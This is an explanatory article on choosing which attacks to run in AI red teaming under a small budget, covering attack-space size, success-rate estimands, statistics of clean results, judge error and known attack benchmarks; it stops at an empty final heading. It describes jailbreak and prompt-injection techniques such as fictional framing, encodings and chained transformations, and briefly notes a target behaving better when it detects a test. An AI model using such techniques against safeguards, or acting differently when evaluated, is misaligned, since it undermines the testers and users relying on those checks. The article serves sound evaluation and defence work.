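# Choosing which attacks to run in AI red teaming when only a few can be tried

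## The attack space and the testing budget

In red teaming, a person or program tests an AI system by attacking it, trying to make it do something its developer does not want, and records what happens. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a controlled process, usually run by the developer, that looks for weaknesses so that someone can fix them. The systems tested are usually large language models, which are the systems behind chatbots, and agents, which are language models that can also browse the web, read files or run code. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of which used automated attackers.

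The *target* is the system under attack. A *trial* is one attack run once against the target and scored, and the *budget* is the number of trials, or the amount of money or time, that the test may use. The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a trial succeeded, often another language model with a written rubric. Two common kinds of attack are the *jailbreak*, which presents a request in a way that gets the target to comply when it would normally refuse, and the *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the task its user gave it.

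Before choosing attacks, the tester needs a *threat model*, which defines what counts as harm, which attack goals are in scope, and what the attacker knows and can do. A rough example is a stranger who has an ordinary account, can't see the model's internals, and wants help with fraud. Without a threat model, nobody can tell whether a given attack belongs in the test.

Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, or ASR, which is the share of trials that the judge marks as successful. Thirty successes in 200 trials make an ASR of 15%. An ASR estimates the chance of success over a defined population of attacks, so it means little until the tester explains how the attacks were chosen. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran twelve simple techniques on the same 520 harmful requests. Against GPT-3.5, an old model, wrapping the request in a fictional story succeeded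 69.9% of the time, telling the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 0% of the time, and the average over all twelve was 14.8%. A careless summary could report any of these three figures as the ASR of GPT-3.5. The wording of the tester's brief also matters. When Feffer and colleagues held the attacker and its method fixed and varied only the instructions, briefs with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and briefs with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones.

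### How the combinations multiply

A tester can vary an attack along several features at once. Take a company that wants to test its customer assistant and can afford 200 trials. Its tester lists six features:

| Feature | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category (fraud, privacy, weapons and so on) | 10 | 10 |
| Technique (role play, fictional framing and so on) | 12 | 120 |
| Encoding (plain text, a cipher and so on) | 6 | 720 |
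| Language | 8 | 5,760 |
| Input channel (typed message, uploaded file, web page, tool output) | 4 | 23,040 |
| Conversation length (one turn, a few, many) | 3 | 69,120 |

The *attack space*, the set of all attacks the tester could run, contains 69,120 attacks here. Two hundred trials cover at most 0.29% of them, and less if the tester repeats an attack.

The table's count is rough and, on the whole, too low. Some cells are empty, because a technique that needs a long conversation cannot run in a single turn. Others hold a great many attacks, since "fraud" covers hundreds of different requests and each can be phrased in many ways. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming tool from the Chinese company Tencent with about 7,248 harmful prompts and around seventy encodings, where the table has six. Pairing each prompt with each encoding gives about half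 a million attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a tool that the security firm Dreadnode advertises as having more than 45 attacks and 450 text transformations, which gives over 20,000 pairings before anyone has picked a harmful goal. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Combining one query with two tactics gives over 8 trillion possible instructions for the attacker.

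The table also assumes one technique per attack, but an attacker can use several. If the tester may chain up to three, with order counting and repeats allowed, then 12 + 144 + 1,728 = 1,884 sequences replace the 12 techniques. The space grows to about 10.9 million cells, even without counting variations in wording, and 200 trials cover one in 54,000 of them.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for writing attacks as chains of text transformations. Each transformation takes a piece of text and returns a changed version, such as a translation, an encoding or a rewrite in a persuasive style. A program applies several transformations in sequence, each to the output of the one before, and the final text goes to the target. Because a transformation can contain arbitrary code or call another language model, the number of possible programs is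 unlimited.

The group then automated the writing of attacks. In each round, a language model saw fifteen example attacks and proposed twenty new ones. The system scored every valid proposal on five harmful requests and added those that beat the average to the pool of examples. This produced 15,891 new attacks on six models of the time, 2,656 of them with an estimated ASR of 40% or more. The individual scores are crude, since 40% of five requests is two successes. Scoring all the attacks still took roughly 79,000 trials, at five requests each.

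Studies seem to disagree on whether chaining makes attacks stronger or only adds more of them. In h4rm3l, success generally rose with the number of transformations in the chain. Bugnot and colleagues ran all 132 ordered pairs of their twelve techniques, and only 5–14% of the pairs, depending on the model, did better than both techniques used alone. The share is about double among the pairs they actually compared, because they had set aside the half in which the two techniques least often survived together. In many pairs, one technique interfered with the other. For example, scrambling the characters first usually left the second technique nothing to work with. No pair helped against all three target models.

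The two studies differ in their targets and techniques, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how the attacks were selected. h4rm3l's search fed its better attacks back in as examples, so the long chains it produced were modelled on chains that had already worked. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, and stopped at pairs because the amount of testing grows exponentially with chain length. A tester who picks long chains at random from the 10.9 million should expect results closer to those of Bugnot and colleagues.

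Doumbouya and colleagues also found that attacks with only slightly different code could differ widely in success. Some of that variation is noise, because each score was based on five requests, but it is still a reason not to assume that an untested cell behaves like its tested neighbour.

### Why trials are scarce

Running every attack is sometimes affordable. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, estimates that 10,000 queries to a model such as GPT-5 cost more than $100, or more than a cent each. At a cent each, one pass through all 69,120 cells would cost about $700. A tester who sends single short messages and grades the responses with a program could therefore run the whole grid. This becomes difficult when the target is an agent, the grading needs an expert, or one run per attack is not enough. At least one of these conditions usually holds in serious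 tests.

Agent runs are long, which makes them expensive. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs with a limit of 50 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Those runs measured how well models can hack, not how well they resist attack, but a long attack on an agent uses tokens in the same way. At $10 a run, the 200 trials would cost $2,000, the full grid $691,000 and the chained space over $100 million. Such prices keep samples small. AISI reports averages over ten runs per model on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

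Hosted agents also limit how fast anyone can query them. Yang and colleagues write that in this kind of testing "coverage must be purchased", and their tool reports the number of exchanges as a separate measure of resource use. Calendar time is also limited. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluations becoming longer and more expensive while developers release models faster.

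Then someone has to grade the answers. The automatic judge in h4rm3l, built on GPT-4, agreed with the human consensus on 78% of responses, while individual humans agreed with it on 93%. Automatic judges have changed since 2024, but a chemist still has to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Assuming an expert needs five minutes per transcript, which is optimistic for agent transcripts, grading 200 trials takes 17 hours. Grading the full grid takes 5,760 hours, or close to three working years.

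Finally, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its likeliest next word, the verdict changed for 5–12% of requests, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. The requests used no attack technique, and the models were far smaller than the ones companies deploy, so the percentages may not carry over. The need for repeated runs does carry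 over, and it reduces the number of attacks a budget can cover. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten when results from several temperatures are combined into one figure. A budget of 200 trials covers 66 cells of the grid at three runs per attack, but only 20 at ten runs.

Testing also has to be repeated for every new target, because an attack that works on one model with one defence may fail on the next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from this problem.

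### What the test is for

Suppose the company's assistant fails on every attack that uses one technique in either of two languages, and on no others. Those attacks fill 1,440 cells, or 2.1% of the grid. One tester suspects the weakness, runs all 200 trials inside that region, and reports an ASR of 100%. A second tester draws 200 cells at random, expects about four successes, and has a 1.5% chance of seeing none. A third tests only the other six languages and reports an ASR of 0%. All three tested the same system honestly, and which of them chose well depends on what the company wanted to know.

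If the goal was to find failures to fix, the tester inside the weak region did best, though 200 confirmations of one fault were far more than the five or so it needed. Yang and colleagues' agent tester stops probing for a type of fault once it has confirmed one instance. That rule is sensible when the aim is a list of distinct faults, but it makes the success count useless as a rate, because testing stops where attacks are succeeding.

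When two systems are compared, neither should get an easier test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs fail this requirement because they compare unlike measurements. For example, the ten best attacks h4rm3l found against Meta's Llama-3-70B did not carry over to the smaller Llama-3-8B. A tester who ran only those ten on both would conclude that the small model was far safer, yet attacks developed against the small model reached 74%. A fair comparison uses a common set of attacks that nobody tuned to either system, or gives each system its own search with equal effort. In either case, the judge and the number of repeats have to match.

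Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding of the three purposes. The company must define the population of attacks the rate refers to, and the tester must draw from that population with known probabilities. The random draw above does this for a population in which all 69,120 cells count equally. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic, but real attackers do not try every cell equally often, so a rate meant to predict failures after release needs weights that reflect what they try.

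### Ways of choosing the 200

Some strategies fix the list of attacks before the first trial. A random draw gives every cell a known chance of selection. A tester can instead try each relevant row of a published table of known attacks. A third option is a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two features, or any three, appears at least once.

Other strategies use *adaptive selection*, choosing each attack based on earlier results. Fuzzing, borrowed from software testing, randomly changes existing inputs and keeps the variants that trigger something new. A tester with a fixed *attack library*, a collection of ready-made attacks, can reorder the queue as results come in so that the attacks most likely to succeed run early. To find the strongest attack, the tester can refine one attempt repeatedly, using the target's replies as a guide. To collect many different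 successes, the tester keeps an *archive*, a grid that stores the best attack found so far for each combination of chosen features. Training a model to attack by rewarding it for success takes the most queries. *Agent Against Agent* reports that this can take 10,000 queries to the target, fifty times the company's whole query budget.

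## What the test should show and how many trials that takes

These methods produce different kinds of numbers, so the tester has to decide what the test should show before choosing a method. Statisticians call the quantity they want to estimate an *estimand*. Four estimands are common in red teaming. The last column of the table gives their values for the company's assistant, again assuming that it fails on every attack that uses one particular technique in either of two languages, and on no others.

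| Estimand | Meaning | Value for the company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average one-shot success | The chance that one attack, drawn from a declared population and run once, succeeds | 2.1% over the grid with equal weights |
| Success@K | The share of goals for which at least one of K attempts succeeds | 65% for 50 random attacks per goal |
| Worst case in a library | The success rate of the most successful attack in a fixed collection | 100% if the library includes an attack from the weak region, otherwise 0% |
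| Existence | Whether any attack in scope succeeds | Yes |

A random attack has a 1 in 48 (2.1%) chance of hitting the weak region. The chance that all fifty miss it is (47/48)^50, or 35%, so the chance that at least one hits it is 65%.

Average one-shot success suits a company that wants to predict how often attacks will get through, provided it knows roughly which attacks people will send. Success@K fits an attacker who can keep trying without penalty. The worst case in a library matters once attackers share what works, because everyone can then use the best attack. For a harm that must never occur, the right question is existence, meaning whether any attack succeeds. One confirmed success answers it, but when there are too many possible attacks to try them all, no number of failures can show that none would succeed.

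Researchers also use stricter definitions. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all K attempts succeed, so its rate falls as K grows, whereas Success@K rises. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, look for *universal jailbreaks*, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 attacks that they assembled at random from 67 building blocks, 63 (6.3%) were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 attacks by hand from the same blocks, and 385 (77%) were universal against the same model. Because the percentage depends so heavily on which attacks are in the pool, a report that gives it must also describe the pool.

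### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a framework for specifying what an ASR estimates. It starts from a threat model with three parts: the *success criteria*, the *goal distribution* (which also gives each harmful request a weight) and the *conditions*. The tester then adds a rule for turning attempts into a score for each goal, such as one attempt per goal or the best of fifty.

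Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the quantities the two rates estimate are worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR is a sound measurement of the quantity it estimates, which depends on the requests and on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "political activities" requests from a published jailbreak study. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two, so a high ASR on those requests is weak evidence about safety.

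Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that varying the sampling settings of Meta's Llama 2 broke it on 89% of requests. An attack that appends an optimised string of characters succeeded on 31%. But the 89% came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

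To see how much of the gap came from the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance on each attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success over 49 attempts.

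The group also tested a smaller Llama 2 on 160 requests without a jailbreak, repeating each request 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Anyone who reports Success@K for an attack should therefore also report it for K repeats of the plain request.

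The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rewording the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack was allowed one. When each was allowed five, the story attack led by 50 points. However, the rewording attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

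### No successes in 200 trials

Suppose the tester draws 200 attacks at random from the grid, runs each one once, and none succeeds. If the average success rate is p, one trial fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

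which is 1.49% for n = 200. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

An upper limit of 1.49% still allows 1,028 successful attacks in a grid of 69,120 cells. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among their 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models of July 2026, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Their building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, so more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result.

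The formula assumes that the tester drew the attacks at random from the population the claim is about, that the trials are independent, and that the judge makes no mistakes. It does not cover 200 attacks that an expert picked, or a search in which earlier results influenced later choices, although reweighting can correct for unequal chances of selection in some samples. It also does not cover attacks outside the population. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, so their 0.3% does not apply to those methods.

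Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the tester runs 20 attacks ten times each and repeats nearly always agree, the test contains about 20 independent trials rather than 200, and the upper limit is 13.9%. Prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another cause a milder version of the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction from survey sampling. It divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 200 trials give about as much information as 105 independent ones.

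Published figures rarely allow this adjustment. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not state how many were harmful. Kaur points out that these figures bound the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but users receive individual responses.

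### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit does not tell the company how much safer to think its assistant is. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system is unsafe and fails at rate p. Under the other, its risk is acceptable and it fails at half that rate. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable:

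likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For p = 1% and n = 200, the ratio is 0.37, so someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 27%.

Kaur uses this to calculate the sample sizes that different standards of evidence require. Each table entry is the number of trials needed to meet the standard if all of them are clean.

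| Standard | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe system passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of being unsafe fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

With 200 trials, the company meets only the weakest standard, and only for a 1% failure rate. An assistant that fails on 1% of attacks would still pass the test 13.4% of the time.

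The top and bottom rows depend on Kaur's choice of half the unsafe rate as the acceptable one, and 1% is hard to tell from 0.5%. If the acceptable system were instead one that never fails, the same 200 clean trials would lower the odds by a factor of 7.5 instead of 2.7. A company should therefore choose both rates, along with the standard, before the test. Kaur bases the standard on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, they have to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

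For rare harms, these numbers exceed any budget. With at most N trials, the lowest unsafe rate for which a clean result can halve the odds is about 0.69 / (N × 0.5). For N = 100,000, that is one failure in 72,000 trials. Below that rate, no passive benchmark, meaning a fixed list of prompts, can certify safety even to the weakest standard in the table. For the company's 200 trials, the boundary is 0.69%. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses can help, because it counts a more common event, which may bring the category back above the boundary.

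Kaur also argues that a clean result can carry more evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1% treated as unsafe, it carries 1.4 times as much. But in a test of that size, an unsafe system should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence that the system is acceptable. It still proves that the failure can happen, which matters if the company's policy is that it never should.

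By the same arithmetic, seven of eight widely used test suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of passing an unsafe system below 5% when the unsafe rate is 1%. All eight are larger than the 200-trial test. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, none has enough prompts. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would draw no unsafe responses from such a system 59% of the time. When comparing two models, the chance of detecting a drop in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

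Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. Two of the suites do not measure resistance to attack, since one tests for needless refusals and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore measures how much a suite of a given size could prove and does not rank the suites by quality. Kaur also compared the prompts of two suites with 9,089 messages from real users and found the prompts far more similar to each other than to the messages. This is expected of adversarial prompts, and the messages came from ordinary use, not real attacks. Still, a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not limit how often a model could fail on another unless something links the two.

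### When the trial is a whole campaign

A skilled attacker tries something, reads the reply and adjusts, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur extends the calculation to this case by treating the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

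Let q1 be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q1) / (1 − q0). If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the ratio is 1/9, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

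If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system, the ratio is 1, and its failure was luck. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, even five failed campaigns lower the odds by less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. The failure of a weak campaign also provides almost no evidence, because it would have failed against an unsafe system too. So a failed campaign is strong evidence only if it would usually succeed on an unsafe system and usually fail on a safe one. A high ASR shows at most that the campaign usually succeeds on unsafe systems.

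These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a published attack method. Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a system the tester knows is unsafe. The company could run its campaign against a version of the assistant with the safeguards switched off. A version with a realistic weakness planted in it would be better, because a campaign that beats an undefended model may still miss a subtle flaw. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. If the target behaves better when it detects a test, the positive control will make the campaign look better at telling unsafe systems from acceptable ones than it is.

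### More attacks or more repeats

Because a model's answers vary between runs, the company could run 200 attacks once each, 20 attacks ten times each, or anything in between. Two sources of variation feed into the error of the average. Attacks differ in their chances of success, and an attack with a middling chance works on some runs and fails on others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the standard formula for N items with R runs each:

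variance of the average = (B + W/R) / N.

B is the variance in success chance between attacks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same attack. Suppose the attacks have a mean success chance of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them. Then B is 0.2² = 0.04, and W is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.05. The square root of the estimate's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

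| Attacks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | unlimited | 4.5 points |

Repeating an attack reduces only W, but adding a new one reduces both terms, so running each attack once gives the most precise average as long as a new attack takes no more effort than a repeat. A tester who runs 20 attacks ten times each and treats the results as 200 independent trials will report an error of 2.1 points when the real error is 4.7.

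Evidence on the size of the two terms comes mostly from outside red teaming. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and about 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs. For the typical model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test, and the best plan was to add questions first and vary the prompt wording only once the questions ran out. Chance may affect the results of attacks more than those of programming problems. In the company's example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by a third. Still, among plans that use 200 trials, the one with the most attacks gives the most precise average whenever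 B is above zero.

Repeating attacks is still worthwhile in several situations, such as when new attacks are expensive to make. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per attack as the square root of (W/B) × (cost of a new attack / cost of a run). If having an expert write each attack costs ten times as much as a run, the company should run each one three or four times.

Another case is when the claim concerns a fixed list, such as twenty past failures that the company retests after every update. The list is the whole population, so B drops out of the formula, and ten runs of each attack give a standard error of 1.6 points. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a fixed budget between tasks and repeats and uses the agreement between runs to tighten the interval. On a coding benchmark, its median interval was 31% narrower than that of uniform random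 sampling with the same 1,100 outputs.

Estimating Success@K also requires repeated runs, because it depends on how the chance of success varies between attacks. Using the average chance of 0.1 in 1 − (1 − p)^10 predicts that 65% of the attacks will succeed at least once in ten runs. If the chances follow a beta distribution (a common model for rates) with the same mean and spread, the prediction falls to 28%, because most attacks then have almost no chance of succeeding and a few have a high chance. Extrapolating to hundreds of attempts is even harder. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the rise in observed success came between small and moderate numbers of samples, so a few repeats can catch many of the attacks that a single run misses.

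Finding the worst attack in a library also requires repeated trials. Suppose the company runs 40 attacks five times each, and every attack has a true success chance of 10%. There is a 97% probability that at least one will succeed two or more times, giving it an observed success rate of at least 40%. The tester should rerun the apparent winner and report only the results of the new runs.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

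All of this assumes that the judge is right. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures it marks as failures. When real successes are rare, most of the reported successes can be mislabeled failures, even if the judge mislabels only a small share of failures.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and marks 6 of the 200 trials as successes, or 3%. Nearly all the trials are real failures, and 2% of 200 is already about four false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

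true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The estimated true rate here is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, about 1.1%. With this judge, the raw ASR is too high when the true rate is below 17% and too low when it is above that. If the observed rate is under 2%, the formula gives a negative number, and the tester should report zero with an interval.

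The interval matters more than the point estimate. The company has to estimate the two error rates from human-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. If it used 100 real failures and 100 real successes, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from 0 to 5.7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so at low success rates it is best to label more failures. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

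The judge in this example is about as good as real ones. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against 600 human labels and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. For chemical weapons, it counted 7.6% of failed attacks as successes, so an observed ASR of 3% in that domain would be compatible with no real successes. These rates need adjusting before they go into the formula, because two-thirds of the labelled sample was split evenly between responses the judge had passed and responses it had failed, which seldom happens in real tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best one counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in the first set and 3.9% in the second. Another was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but more than a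 third of the successes it reported were false.

A judge can also fail badly on one kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. They measured an ASR of 96.0% with a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that used a detailed rubric. They also read 50 responses from one of the targets and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

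The correction assumes that error rates measured on one set of responses hold on another, but judge accuracy can vary between sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) used 6,642 human labels on responses to five attacks and found that judges' accuracy changed with the attack, the target and the type of harm, and was often close to chance. The labels cover only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged. These are hard cases, so the figures make judges look worse than they are on a full set that includes plain refusals. The variation is still a good reason to take the labelled responses from the same target and the same attacks as the test itself.

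Comparisons between systems are particularly vulnerable to judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

Making more attempts at a goal raises the chance of a false alarm. If the judge has a specificity of 98% and its errors are independent, a goal on which all 50 attempts fail still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that resisted every attempt could therefore have a Success@50 of 64%. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with an attack that samples up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. For Success@K, people should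 check the judge's final verdict on each goal as well as its verdicts on single responses.

A judge that misses successes instead makes the success rate look too low. If it flags no successes in 200 random trials, the 1.49% limit applies only to the rate at which it flags responses. The limit on the true rate is 1.49% divided by the judge's sensitivity, or 1.7% if the sensitivity is 90%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. At that sensitivity, the limit would be 7.4%, and without human labels the company would not know which limit applied.

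## Starting from a table of known attacks

The company can fill its 200 trials most quickly by taking attacks that someone has already written down. Each row in a curated table usually holds a harmful request, a technique that disguises it and a rule for judging the answer. Some tables hold only the requests, and the tester adds the techniques.

### How people build a table

The builder of the table starts with a taxonomy of harms and a list of techniques, then writes prompts for each combination. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI did this for hacking. Its taxonomy has eight attacker capabilities, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. People wrote 1,849 prompts, or about 12 for each of the 160 combinations. Scale also fixes its scoring rules before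 testing. Graders rate the prompt before they read the response, because a harmless response makes the prompt look more innocent.

The last step is to remove near-duplicates. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores the similarity of every pair. The builder keeps one prompt from each group with similarity scores above a threshold. For AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests, the result depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used a similarity threshold of 0.9 and kept 207 requests. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, combined software with human reading and counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench.

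Duplicate requests weaken the evidence from a test in which every attack fails, just as repeated runs do. If requests for the same behaviour always succeed or fail together, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after 520 failed attacks is 5.0% rather than 0.57%.

### The best-known tables

AdvBench is repetitive partly because of how it was made. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes writing 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showing five of them to an uncensored language model and asking for ten more. HarmBench sorts its requests into seven subject categories and separates standard requests from "contextual" ones, which concern more specific tasks that a search engine would not easily help with. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests, so a tester who runs only the 200 standard ones may overestimate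 how well a model resists attack. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, added stored attacks and fixed test settings for tracking attacks and defences over time.

Researchers still use all three. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* used 50 AdvBench requests to measure past success and JailbreakBench for its final tests, and Feffer and colleagues used HarmBench's implementation of an attack. But the original requests are now easy for most models to refuse when no attack technique is used. Golchin and Wetter tested them on ten models released between 2024 and 2026, and on average the models complied with 3.9% of the requests in the pruned AdvBench and 10.6% of those in HarmBench's standard set.

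The techniques need a library of their own. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into 30 runnable attacks, at an average of 28 minutes each. Under each paper's own test settings, the success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower, and these differences nearly cancelled out. The group included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and left out attacks that use images or a model's internals. For five attacks, the average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. A tester who rebuilds an attack from its description alone may therefore produce a weaker version and overestimate how well a system resists the original.

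AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts in 12 hazard categories and 109 tested models across the family. AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark, still a draft, first grades a system on harmful prompts without an attack. It then applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports the drop in performance as the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models that MLCommons tested this way scored worse under attack. The published results do not name the systems, so a buyer cannot use them to choose between products.

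The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, describes an eight-phase procedure, from planning to remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, explained how testers using the draft version turn known threats into tests. They map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then match threats from published taxonomies to those points. Engineers later rerun the successful attacks to check that old faults have not returned. Mapping the company's assistant this way would add tests of uploaded files and tool outputs, which AdvBench's typed requests do not cover.

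### Cutting a table to 200 trials

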